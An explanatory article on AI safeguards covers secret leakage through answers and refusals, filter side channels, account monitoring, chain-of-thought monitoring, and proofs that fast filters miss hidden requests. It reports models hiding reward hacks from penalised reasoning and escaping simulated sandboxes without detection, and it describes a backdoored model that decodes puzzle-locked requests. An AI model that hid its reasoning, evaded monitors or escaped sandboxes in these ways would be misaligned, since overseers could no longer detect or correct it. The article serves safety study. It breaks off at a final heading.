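Some secrets have no fixed wording to search for. Suppose an assistant can read an employee's salary, recorded as a whole number of thousands of dollars from 0 to 1,023. It is not allowed to state the salary, but it will say whether the salary exceeds any figure the user names. If the user first asks about 511, either answer cuts the 1,024 possible salaries to 512. Each further question about the middle of the remaining range halves the number again, so ten answers leave only one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

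If the salary is 83, the user would ask whether it is more than 511, 255, 127, 63, 95, 79, 87, 83, 81 and 82. The answers would be no, no, no, yes, no, yes, no, no, yes and yes. Together these answers determine the salary, although none of them states it.

The operator could let the assistant compare salaries only with fixed figures, such as 50 and 100. Users could then learn only which of three bands a salary is in, however many questions they asked. The operator could also look for suspicious series of questions. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system for this, described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. It links each new question to the most similar earlier one and judges whether the pattern of links looks like an attempt to extract hidden instructions. Against two attacks that adapt to the model's answers, it cut exact leaks to 1 percent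 or less and partial leaks to 9 percent or less. The researchers warn that low measured leakage doesn't prove confidentiality. The system also can't connect questions that several people ask from separate accounts.

A model can reveal a secret even when nobody asks about it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word. A second copy of the model then read two stories and chose the one that matched a given word. Five of the seven models chose correctly 64 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One story whose secret word was "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant".

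Stricter instructions reversed the leak without stopping it. When Holtzman and West told Claude Opus 4.6 to avoid every theme connected with its word, its stories strayed so far from the word that the reader chose wrongly 75 percent of the time. Someone who knew about this tendency could reverse the choice and be right just as often.

A model can also leak a number by avoiding it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight models to protect a number and then gave them harmless, unrelated tasks. All eight refused to state the number when asked directly. For each model, the researchers chose numbers for it to protect and trained a decoder on its answers. With the most revealing tasks, the decoder recovered 82 percent of the four-digit numbers that Claude Opus 4.6 was protecting, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000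 tries. Replacing a one-line instruction with a detailed confidentiality policy raised the share of digits recovered from Opus 4.6 from 5 to 64 percent, probably because the model then avoided the protected digits more consistently.

This attack works only if the attacker knows how long the number is, and it failed on four-digit numbers with two of the eight models. It was also much weaker on realistic personal facts, such as health conditions. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent, the trained decoder detected 14 percent of the facts present, compared with 8 percent for a model that only looked for hints in the text.

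### Output that does not depend on the secret

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the underlying problem in ordinary programs. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the owner has to receive a bill, and the program could hide data in the amount. For example, a charge of $5.83 might stand for a salary of 83. The program could also send data by varying how heavily it uses the computer, which another program could observe. Lampson called this second path a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

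The setting of a story can carry information in the same way, although Lampson was worried about programs that leak on purpose. He proposed letting the customer determine whatever goes into these channels, for instance by having the bill calculated from a published price list. Since complete enforcement could take a lot of resources, he suggested limiting how much information can escape instead. The fixed salary bands set such a limit, because an answer that picks one of three bands carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while the exact salary needs 10 bits.

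A later theory, noninterference, sets the strict standard. According to SRI, the research institute where it was developed, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs that the other sees. For a model that holds a secret s and receives a request x, this means

P(output | x, s) = P(output | x, s′)

for every request and every other possible secret s′. The user then learns nothing about the secret, however cleverly they analyse the output.

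The models that Holtzman and West tested came close to this standard when they wrote short jokes. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. The reader did no better than chance because the secret had almost no effect on the jokes.

### When a refusal confirms a guess

A refusal is also an output, so it can reveal a secret. Suppose the operator of the salary assistant adds a filter that blocks any answer containing the employee's salary. The user's eighth question is whether the salary exceeds 83, and the model writes, "No, it does not exceed 83." The filter let seven similar answers through but blocks this one, so the user learns the salary two questions early.

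In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in filters that stop a model from repeating its training data. If the model can produce a passage while the filter is on, the passage was probably not in the training data. If it can't, even when the prompt repeats the passage many times, the filter has probably blocked the passage because it was in the training data. By testing code written at different times, the researchers worked out that GitHub had last collected Copilot's training data around October 2021.

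They also showed that a filter can leak secrets the model never learned. They added 1,000 private keys, the long codes that give access to servers, to the blocklist of a simulated filter. The models had not been trained on these keys. By checking which continuations the filter blocked, they recovered about 90 percent of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries for each.

A filter that blocks only a complete 16-character code is almost no help to a user testing guesses, since letters and digits allow 62¹⁶ combinations, but it misses a code split over two answers. Blocking short fragments catches the split code, but it also lets a user confirm the code one fragment at a time by seeing which guesses are blocked.

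Limiting the number of blocked answers per user makes guessing harder. Nayan and colleagues describe another defence, PromptKeeper, which replaces a suspicious answer with one the model writes from dummy instructions that don't contain the secret. If the user asks the model to repeat a guess, the model can then repeat it whether it is right or wrong, so the user can't tell from the answer whether the guess was right. This works only if the software doesn't block the replacement for containing the guess.

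Filters that compare questions from different users could help against people working together, but they can also reveal to one user what another has submitted. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter that rejected images resembling any earlier upload. They could upload an image and tell every time whether another user had already submitted it.

### Withholding the secret or guarding the output

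An operator can prevent all these leaks from the model by never putting the secret in its context. Deep et al. and Serpa et al. both recommend this for passwords. A tool can hold the database password and run the search, so the model sees only the results. The database can check which customer is logged in and return only that customer's record. When an assistant that knows private facts about a user drafts a message to the user's colleagues, the software can start a new context without those facts.

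The noninterference equation helps an operator decide what to leave out of the model's input. If a secret should make no difference to what the user sees, the model doesn't need it to write the answer, and withholding it doesn't make the answer worse. But a negotiating agent needs to know, directly or indirectly, the highest price its client will pay, and the seller can learn something about that limit from every offer the agent accepts or declines. The operator can reduce the leak by having ordinary software compare each offer with the limit and pass the model only the decision to accept or decline.

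Operators can't withhold standing instructions from the model, because it has to follow them, and users can infer many of them from its behaviour. The operator should write them assuming that users will read them. If an older system still needs a password in the context, an output filter that blocks the exact password is worth adding until the operator can move the password into a tool.

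## What is gained by monitoring without blocking?

Unlike the filter in the salary example, a filter in monitoring-only mode can't confirm a user's guess, because it never blocks an answer. The drawback is that harmful answers reach the user. A company may accept this because it is testing a filter before letting it block answers, wants developers to make their own decisions, or is looking for accounts to investigate or close.

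### Testing a filter on live traffic

Anthropic's 0.05 percent figure for its 2026 filter comes from a shadow deployment, a test on live traffic. The filter scored real conversations for a month, and Cunningham and colleagues counted the queries it would have refused.

A shadow deployment is useful because a filter can behave differently on live traffic than on prepared data. The team had set both the separate filters and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chats, but on live traffic the separate filters would have refused almost twice as large a share of queries as the exchange classifier. A company can discover such a difference and adjust the threshold before any user gets a false refusal.

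A shadow deployment can't show how people will react to being refused. Once the filter starts blocking, a chemistry student or an attacker may reword a refused question several times, which would change the flag rate. A shadow deployment also can't show how many harmful exchanges the filter missed.

### Labels that leave the decision to the developer

According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, developers can get moderation scores in the same request that generates a text. Their software can then show the text, hide it or send it to a person. Microsoft labels but doesn't filter text at the lowest of its four severity levels.

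Labeling text instead of blocking it works well when products need different rules. If a moderation assistant quotes a threat in its report, the report may get a high score for violence even though the assistant has done its job. The assistant's developer can ignore the score, while the developer of a homework app for children would probably hide the same text. A provider that blocked the text in both products would wrongly block the moderation report.

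But a label protects nobody unless the developer's software acts on it. OpenAI recommends that a person review outputs before anyone uses them, wherever possible, and especially for code and high-stakes work. The reviewer should be able to see the source material, such as the original notes behind a summary, because a fluent summary can contain errors that a score or a quick reading would miss.

### Reviewing accounts afterwards

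Providers also look for patterns of misuse after the model has answered. Microsoft monitors its service for abuse in addition to using filters. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement" separately from the safeguards that work while the model is answering.

To act against an account, a provider has to know which user sent the messages. If a thousand people use the model behind ChatGPT through another company's app, OpenAI may see only that company's traffic. OpenAI recommends that developers send a "safety identifier", a string that stays the same for each user. It advises them to create this by hashing the username or email address, which converts it into a code that doesn't show the original. OpenAI can then connect one person's messages without receiving their name, and one user's misuse is less likely to interrupt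 service for everyone else. This works only for apps whose developers choose to send the identifiers.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges and its filter flags 0.05 percent of them, which is 5,000. If 50 of those are harmful, only 1 percent of the flags are correct. The other 4,950 are mistakes, although the filter was right about 99.95 percent of the harmless exchanges. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only 50 exchanges, or about five per million harmless ones.

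The 50 is invented, because we can't tell from Anthropic's flag rate how many flags were correct. The table shows what would result from each of three responses to the flags.

| Response to every flag | The 50 harmful exchanges | The 4,950 harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | The user doesn't get it | The user gets a false refusal |
| Close the account | The user has the answer but loses access | An innocent user loses access |
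| Have a person review it | The user has the answer, but the company can investigate | A stranger reads a private exchange |

Reviewing the 5,000 flagged exchanges would take 250 hours at three minutes each, while reading all 10 million would take 500,000 hours. A reviewer would find one harmful exchange in every hundred flagged, which is tedious but feasible. Reviewers could start with the exchanges that have the highest scores, or with accounts that have several flags.

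Automatic blocking is harder to justify. Let p be the share of flags that are correct, H the harm that blocking one harmful answer prevents, and C the cost of one false refusal. Blocking does more good than harm if

pH > (1 − p)C

With p at 1 percent, H must be more than 99 times C. A detailed answer about making a nerve agent would easily meet this condition, so a weapons filter can reasonably block even if nearly all its flags are wrong, though an insult filter probably can't. Wrongly closing an account does much more harm than wrongly refusing one answer, so closing accounts automatically would require far more accurate flags.

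### When late detection helps

Late detection is most useful against harm that takes many sessions. If a filter has an independent 20 percent chance of flagging each session of a harmful project, the chance that it flags at least one of the first ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The company can then stop the rest of the project. But a user whose wording escapes the filter once will often escape it again, so the real chance is probably lower. A reviewer can partly make up for this by reading an account's whole history after a single flag, including sessions that looked innocent on their own.

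A filter has only one chance to stop an irreversible action, because flagging the action later doesn't undo it. If an agent has sent a client's contract to a stranger, a reviewer who discovers this the next day can warn the client and fix the fault, but can't get the contract back. A developer can instead log ordinary steps for later review and make the agent wait for approval before it pays, deletes or sends anything. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, notes in *Technical primer* (2026) that detection can trigger either automated safeguards or human review.

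### Reading a model's reasoning without penalising it

A monitor can also read a model's private reasoning, called its chain of thought. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, used one model to look for reward hacking in another model's programming work. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The monitor could catch far more of it by reading the reasoning than by reading only the actions and outputs. GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, even though o3-mini was the more capable model.

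A developer might then want to train the model by lowering its reward whenever its reasoning mentions a cheat. *CoT Monitoring* found that this could make a model more capable and better behaved when the training pressure was light. But the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheat. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.3, a successful cheat earns 1, and mentioning the cheat lowers the reward by 0.5. Cheating openly then earns 0.5 and cheating silently earns 1, so training favours silent cheating.

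Google avoids this by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Monitors may read the reasoning, and developers can respond by stopping an agent or repairing a test that rewards cheating. The reasoning is informative because the model's reward doesn't depend on what it writes there.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, support the policy with a case in which Google broke it by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report, which describes the run as small and not part of any production model.

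| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The hacks it mentioned in its reasoning fell from 89 to 80, so anyone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The hacks it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would still have caught most of the hacks at the end, but it would have missed about four times as many as at the start.

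In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra cheating, because the comparison covers what the model mentioned, not how often it cheated.

### How far visible reasoning can still be relied on

Even without a penalty, a model's reasoning can become less informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring this reasoning a promising but possibly fragile way to oversee AI, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening,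 "some faster than we anticipated".

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. This is a large loss for monitoring, because a monitor that reads the reasoning can't see thinking that a model never writes down. Longer or harder tasks should still leave some of the work visible. It is uncertain, though, how well a limit measured on mathematics applies to planning something harmful, which may need much less than 40 minutes of thought.

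AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when told to, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

A third test used a monitor that saw only a model's actions. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model that AISI identified only by a code name reached 32 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs, which the 45 percent figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with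 its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

That monitor couldn't read the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reading it has stopped working. If anything, the reasoning is more valuable now that watching actions alone has become less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI treats monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm, and says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

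OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes of the decline. Models that predict ordinary text more accurately after their first stage of training are better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

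The decline may not be equally steady for both abilities. Cheng reported in autumn 2026 that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody had known this because the test didn't exist when the model came out. If Cheng is right, a developer's training choices may matter as much as a model's general ability, and developers can change those choices more easily than they can give up better models.

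### What a company must do when it sees a threat

A company that finds a threat of violence while reviewing a conversation has to decide whether to tell the police. In *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Kitson (2026) describes this as a dispute between a responsibility to report such threats and a duty to protect users' confidentiality.

The case behind it is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, in February 2026. Eight victims died, including five pupils, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegations that OpenAI flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT but failed to warn the police, and that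 it never delivered the safety reforms it promised, despite public apologies from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies this.

In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press notes that the magazine didn't disclose its sources, so the account is weaker evidence than records produced in court. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says the chatbot reportedly gave advice on avoiding "another account ban", which implies that OpenAI had already banned the shooter once. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious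 questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

If the province's account is right, the monitoring worked but the response to it failed, so a more sensitive filter would not have helped. A ban can make matters worse if the person opens a new account, because the company may no longer connect the new conversations with the old ones. The case for a duty to warn is that the company may be the only outsider who has seen the threat, and the police can find out things the company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun.

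Privacy is one argument against a broad duty. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts that they will never act on, and some may stop asking for help if they expect a visit from the police. Another argument is that reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the flags in the earlier example concern threats, and reviewers confirm 45 of the 50 real ones but also 2 percent of the 4,950 harmless exchanges. They would then send the police 45 real threats and 99 false ones, so about two thirds of the reports would concern harmless people.

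A narrower duty could apply only to specific and credible threats, such as when a user names a target and a date and mentions having a weapon. This would reduce false reports but miss attackers who never state a plan so clearly. Reviewers could also look at the rest of an account's history before deciding, which would make their reports more accurate but require them to read more private conversations.

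The law would also affect how much companies monitor. If the duty applied only to threats a company had seen, a company could avoid it by reviewing less. If it also applied to threats the company should have seen, companies would have a reason to read far more of what their users write. When someone uses a model through another company's app, the model's provider may have only a hashed identifier, so the app's developer would have to supply a name before the police could find the person.

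## Which differences between the two rules can be exploited?

Reviewing accounts reveals a gap only after someone has used it, but a developer can look for gaps earlier by checking two conditions. A difference between the reading rule and the writing rule is exploitable when there is both a route for forbidden content that the stricter rule doesn't check and a model that will carry the content along it.

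The classifier for child-abuse images has a very loose reading rule and a very strict writing rule, but nobody can exploit the difference because the classifier returns only scores, not images. With a general language model that labels threats, an attacker could exploit the difference, but only by getting the model to write a threat in a reply that the site displays without checking.

A developer can therefore close a gap by removing the route or by training the model to avoid using it. Removing the route is more reliable, because training only lowers the chance that the model will use it. But removing the route usually means losing something useful too. For example, taking away an assistant's ability to send email stops it from sending a contract to a stranger but also from answering Alice.

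Sometimes the reading rule is stricter. Anthropic blocked pages containing test answers, but an agent could still have read them through a translation service until Anthropic blocked that service too.

| Difference | What can cross | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The filter has much less computing power than the model | A request or answer that the model can work out and the filter can't | Checks on the model's reasoning or activations, or a stronger filter |
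| The filter sees a shortened or different form of the input | Whatever the filter's version leaves out | Giving the filter everything the model receives, including earlier messages |
| Nobody checks one source or output channel | Planted instructions on the way in, private data on the way out | Checking that channel or removing it |
| The model's output returns as trusted input | A stranger's claim or instruction, stored as the model's own note | A flow label that stays with the text |
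| The block comes too late | The text or action that got out before the block | Holding output back until the check has finished |
| The refusal reveals which layer acted | Clues about what an attacker should change | One message for all layers, and a limit on attempts |

### Filters that understand less than the model

A filter usually has to decide quickly and with little computation. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), filters therefore rely on a fairly shallow analysis, while the model may reason at length about the same text. A request that takes a lot of work to interpret can look harmless to the filter even though the model understands it. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) found this gap in computing power in deployed products.

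A cascade sends an exchange to a larger filter only when a small filter flags it, so it doesn't help with attacks the small filter misses. A company could also send some exchanges to the larger filter at random. If it sent 1 percent, an attacker who made 100 requests would have a 63 percent chance of having at least one checked by the larger filter (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This would do little to stop a single request, but it could expose someone who needs many answers.

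*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends monitoring the model's reasoning. A model that disguises its final answer may still discuss the request in plain words while working on it. But this check will catch less as models get better at thinking without writing anything down.

A powerful filter can also fail because it doesn't receive everything the model does. Suppose a user describes a dangerous project in one message and then writes, "Now give me the amounts for the third step." A filter that examines only the latest message, as Microsoft's harm filters do, receives a request that could be about a recipe. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters consider the conversation history and handle common encodings, structured data and text inside images.

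Long documents cause a similar problem. If a filter reads only the first 8,000 tokens of a 50,000-token document, 84 percent of the document goes unchecked. The developer can have the filter read the document in sections, but it may then miss a request that is split across sections.

Even a check that covers the whole text can be unreliable if it was trained only on short texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing designs for activation probes worked poorly when inputs went from short to long. Their new designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to work well in other unfamiliar conditions, such as multi-turn conversations. They tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

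Giving a checker less to read can also be a deliberate protection. In Google's Chrome browser, for example, one model checks descriptions of proposed actions and never sees the web page. This works as long as the description includes whatever makes the action harmful. If the description were just "submit the form" and left out what the agent had typed, the agent could send private data in the form and the checker couldn't detect it.

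### Unchecked channels and text that comes back

A developer can find unchecked channels by listing everything the model reads and everything it can write to. Suppose a product has five inputs, such as user messages and search results, and four outputs, such as replies and web requests. Content could take 5 × 4 = 20 routes from input to output. Adding a tool that accepts and returns text raises this to 6 × 5 = 30. The developer needs only two new checks to cover the ten new routes, but forgetting either one leaves several routes open.

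Tool results need particular attention because, as Timm and colleagues note, models sometimes treat them as more authoritative than the user's messages. If nobody checks them, both conditions of the test are likely to hold. The web request in the tax-credit example is the same kind of channel on the output side.

The model's own output can also become an input. Suppose an assistant reads an email from a stranger who claims that a supplier has changed its bank account, and saves a note: "Supplier has a new account, use this number." Days later, the user asks it to pay the supplier. Nothing in the note shows that the claim came from a stranger, and the software might not check the note because the assistant wrote it.

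OpenAI's rule that a model's earlier messages have no authority would help if the note contained only an instruction. But the note also contains a false account number, which the assistant might treat as correct even if it ignores the instruction. The same thing can happen between agents, when one reads the email and another receives its summary as a message from a fellow agent.

A flow label can close this gap if it stays with the note. On Friday, the software would detect that the account number came from an outside email and ask the user to approve the payment. After a few months, though, much of the assistant's memory would probably carry such labels, so users need a way to mark a fact as trusted, for instance after phoning the supplier to confirm the account.

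### Blocks that come too late

Anthropic offered invited red-teamers money to break its prototype filters. An error in the software around the filter let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. That is roughly 100 words, enough to include a quantity or a missing step. Sharma and colleagues traced one report, which seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, to this error.

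The filter had correctly classified the answer as harmful, so a test of its accuracy would have counted this as a success. Only someone looking at what the user received would have seen the leak. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red-teamers should test the surrounding software as well as the filter.

Fixing this error would not have stopped the harmful text that a streaming filter lets through before its first flag. Holding back the latest text would catch some of it but delay the answer. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 128-token buffer delays each word by about 2.6 seconds. This may be too slow for casual conversation but acceptable for questions about dangerous chemicals.

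### Refusals that show which layer acted

A refusal that shows whether the input filter, the model or the output filter stopped a request could help an attacker decide which one to try to get past. Many login pages avoid a similar problem by giving the same message for an unknown username and a wrong password. Separate messages would let a stranger discover which usernames exist and then concentrate on guessing their passwords.

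Suppose two filters each have one weakness among 50 possibilities. An attacker who can't tell which filter acted may have to try 50 × 50 = 2,500 combinations. If the refusal identifies the filter, the attacker can work on one at a time and needs at most about 100 attempts. Such a refusal reveals information about the safeguards, not forbidden content, and a developer may never have thought to keep that information secret.

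Using the same wording for every refusal removes the most obvious clue to which filter was triggered, but timing can still reveal it. An input filter stops a request before any text appears, while an output filter may stop an answer halfway through. Limiting the number of blocked attempts helps regardless of the clue.

Identical refusal messages are less useful to honest users, who may want to know what went wrong. A company can reduce this problem by naming the topic that caused the refusal but not the layer that made the decision.

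### A puzzle that takes time to open

No small filter, however well designed, can overcome the gap in computing power for every possible model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this using time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography.

A time-lock puzzle locks a message so that opening it takes a chosen amount of computation, which extra processors can't speed up much. Creating the puzzle is quick. In the original design, proposed by Rivest, Shamir and Wagner in 1996, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

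s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on, t times. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers would hardly be faster than one.

The creator knows p and q and can take a shortcut. They first calculate

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

and then s = r^e mod n, which gives the same answer. For example, let p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 55. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The creator finds that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 40, and that 2²⁴ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. The shortcut saves little here, but if t were a billion and the primes were of realistic size, the creator would need only a few thousand multiplications.

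Ball and colleagues assume that nobody else can find a shortcut. Cryptographers commonly make this assumption, but nobody has proved it. A quantum computer could break the original time-lock puzzle, but researchers have proposed others based on problems thought to resist quantum computers.

### Why a fast input filter can miss a hidden request

Theorem 1 starts with a program, G, that writes innocent prompts like those an honest user might send. G chooses its words partly at random, so a string of random bits determines which prompt it writes. G must be able to write very many different prompts, or the string would be too short to hide anything.

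A second program, G′, writes prompts for an attacker. It works like G but replaces the random bits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. These bits also look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. The resulting prompt might be an ordinary request for a poem about autumn, in which the hidden message affects only the choice between equally natural words.

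The theorem also needs a model, M′, that can find the message. M′ is an ordinary model, M, with an added routine that works out which bits produced the prompt, solves the puzzle and decrypts the message. If the message is one of a set of harmful requests, M′ answers it. If not, M′ answers the visible prompt as M would.

The bits are hard to work out because a word doesn't always identify the bits used to choose it. Suppose G uses a certain word with a probability of one in four. It could draw two random bits and use the word only if they are 00. If the prompt contains a different word, the bits could have been 01, 10 or 11, and M′ can't determine which. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the leftover randomness, about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3), into the choice of the next word. Over the whole prompt, no randomness is lost and M′ can recover the string.

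The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, it could also distinguish a locked puzzle from random bits, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. So for any filter that runs in far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1,

|P(block | prompt from G′) − P(block | prompt from G)| ≤ δ

and δ shrinks as the numbers in the puzzle get longer. A filter that blocks 0.1 percent of innocent prompts can therefore block only about 0.1 percent of the attacker's. To block them all, it would have to block nearly every innocent prompt as well.

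Testing M′ with innocent prompts wouldn't reveal the added routine either, because M′ answers almost all of them exactly as M would. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers could easily conclude that M′ is safe.

A filter could instead reword every prompt, which might destroy a message hidden in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues prove that this defense has a limit too, using watermarks, hidden marks that show which model wrote a text. If a watermark survives all the edits a filter may make, an attacker can use it to signal to a model built to detect it. But no known watermark survives every edit, so thorough rewording might still work. It would also change some prompts that need exact wording, such as a poem the user wants corrected.

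### Answers whose harm is hard to judge

The output filter in Theorem 4 sees the prompt as well as the answer, so in practice it is an exchange classifier. It may run for longer than the model, but it must be efficient, meaning that its running time can't grow faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem, explains that this limit prevents the filter from breaking the cryptography.

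The theorem measures harm with a function, H, that gives each answer a score, with 0 for harmless answers and higher scores for more harmful ones. Neither the model nor the filter can look up the score. Ball and colleagues think of H as the harm an answer turns out to cause in the world, which becomes known only after someone has acted on the answer.

In the proof, a specially built model hides a message, locked in a puzzle, in the wording of an ordinary-looking answer, just as G′ hides one in a prompt. The model has the primes, so it can create the puzzle quickly, but it makes the puzzle too hard for any efficient filter to solve. The proof then defines a new measure, H′, which scores an answer by its hidden message. The answer is harmful by that measure, but the filter can't distinguish it from a harmless one.

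The theorem is meant for cases in which harm is hard to judge for ordinary reasons, though an answer like this may seem unrealistic. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients. Every sentence might look reasonable, and the harm might appear only when the company follows the plan.

Where harm is easy to recognise, as when an answer contains a known password, an output filter is easy to build and the theorem doesn't apply. Instructions for a weapon are an intermediate case. If a novice can read and follow them, a capable filter can probably recognise them too. But *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, concludes that output filters fail if they have less computing power than whoever uses the answer. A user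 can leave a computer running overnight, while a filter in a chat product has to decide almost at once.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Theorem 1 applies only to filters that are much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to existing products. The largest Llama Guard filter they cite has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. They also argue that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, because a company could use it in place of the model, and that the company would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

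This second argument is weaker. A filter that only returns "pass" or "block" can do much less damage than a model that writes answers and uses tools, so a company might reasonably trust the filter without trusting the model. It could also have a second copy of the model check the first, at perhaps twice the cost. *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, confirms that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but adds that an attacker might still fool such a filter with prompts designed for it.

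The theorem also doesn't give a size below which a filter is too small. It compares t steps with t^ε steps, a gap that widens as the puzzle gets harder. If ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a million steps, the theorem would apply only to a filter that ran in far fewer than a thousand. A filter a tenth the size of its model isn't necessarily that much faster, so a company can't use the theorem to determine whether its own filter is powerful enough.

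A more serious limit is that the attack needs a specially built model. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem doesn't show that any given deployed model is vulnerable. An ordinary model has no routine for finding puzzles in the word choices of its prompts, so it would just write a poem in response to the prompt about autumn.

Ball and colleagues admit that M′ may be "contrived", but they argue that artificial weaknesses have often foreshadowed real ones. Their example is a 2016 attack on contracts that run as programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Thieves stole more than 60 million dollars by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Ball and colleagues also point out that Theorem 1 doesn't require the attacker and the model to share a secret, so anyone who knows the method could use M′. But someone would first have to build M′ or train a model that behaves like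 it.

The theorem therefore matters most to people who have to guard a model they don't trust. A regulator might want one filter that works with any company's model, including one in which the developer has hidden something. Theorem 1 shows that no fast external filter is guaranteed to do this. A company that filters its own honestly trained model is at less risk from M′, though a weak filter still leaves it open to simpler attacks.

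### What external filters can still do

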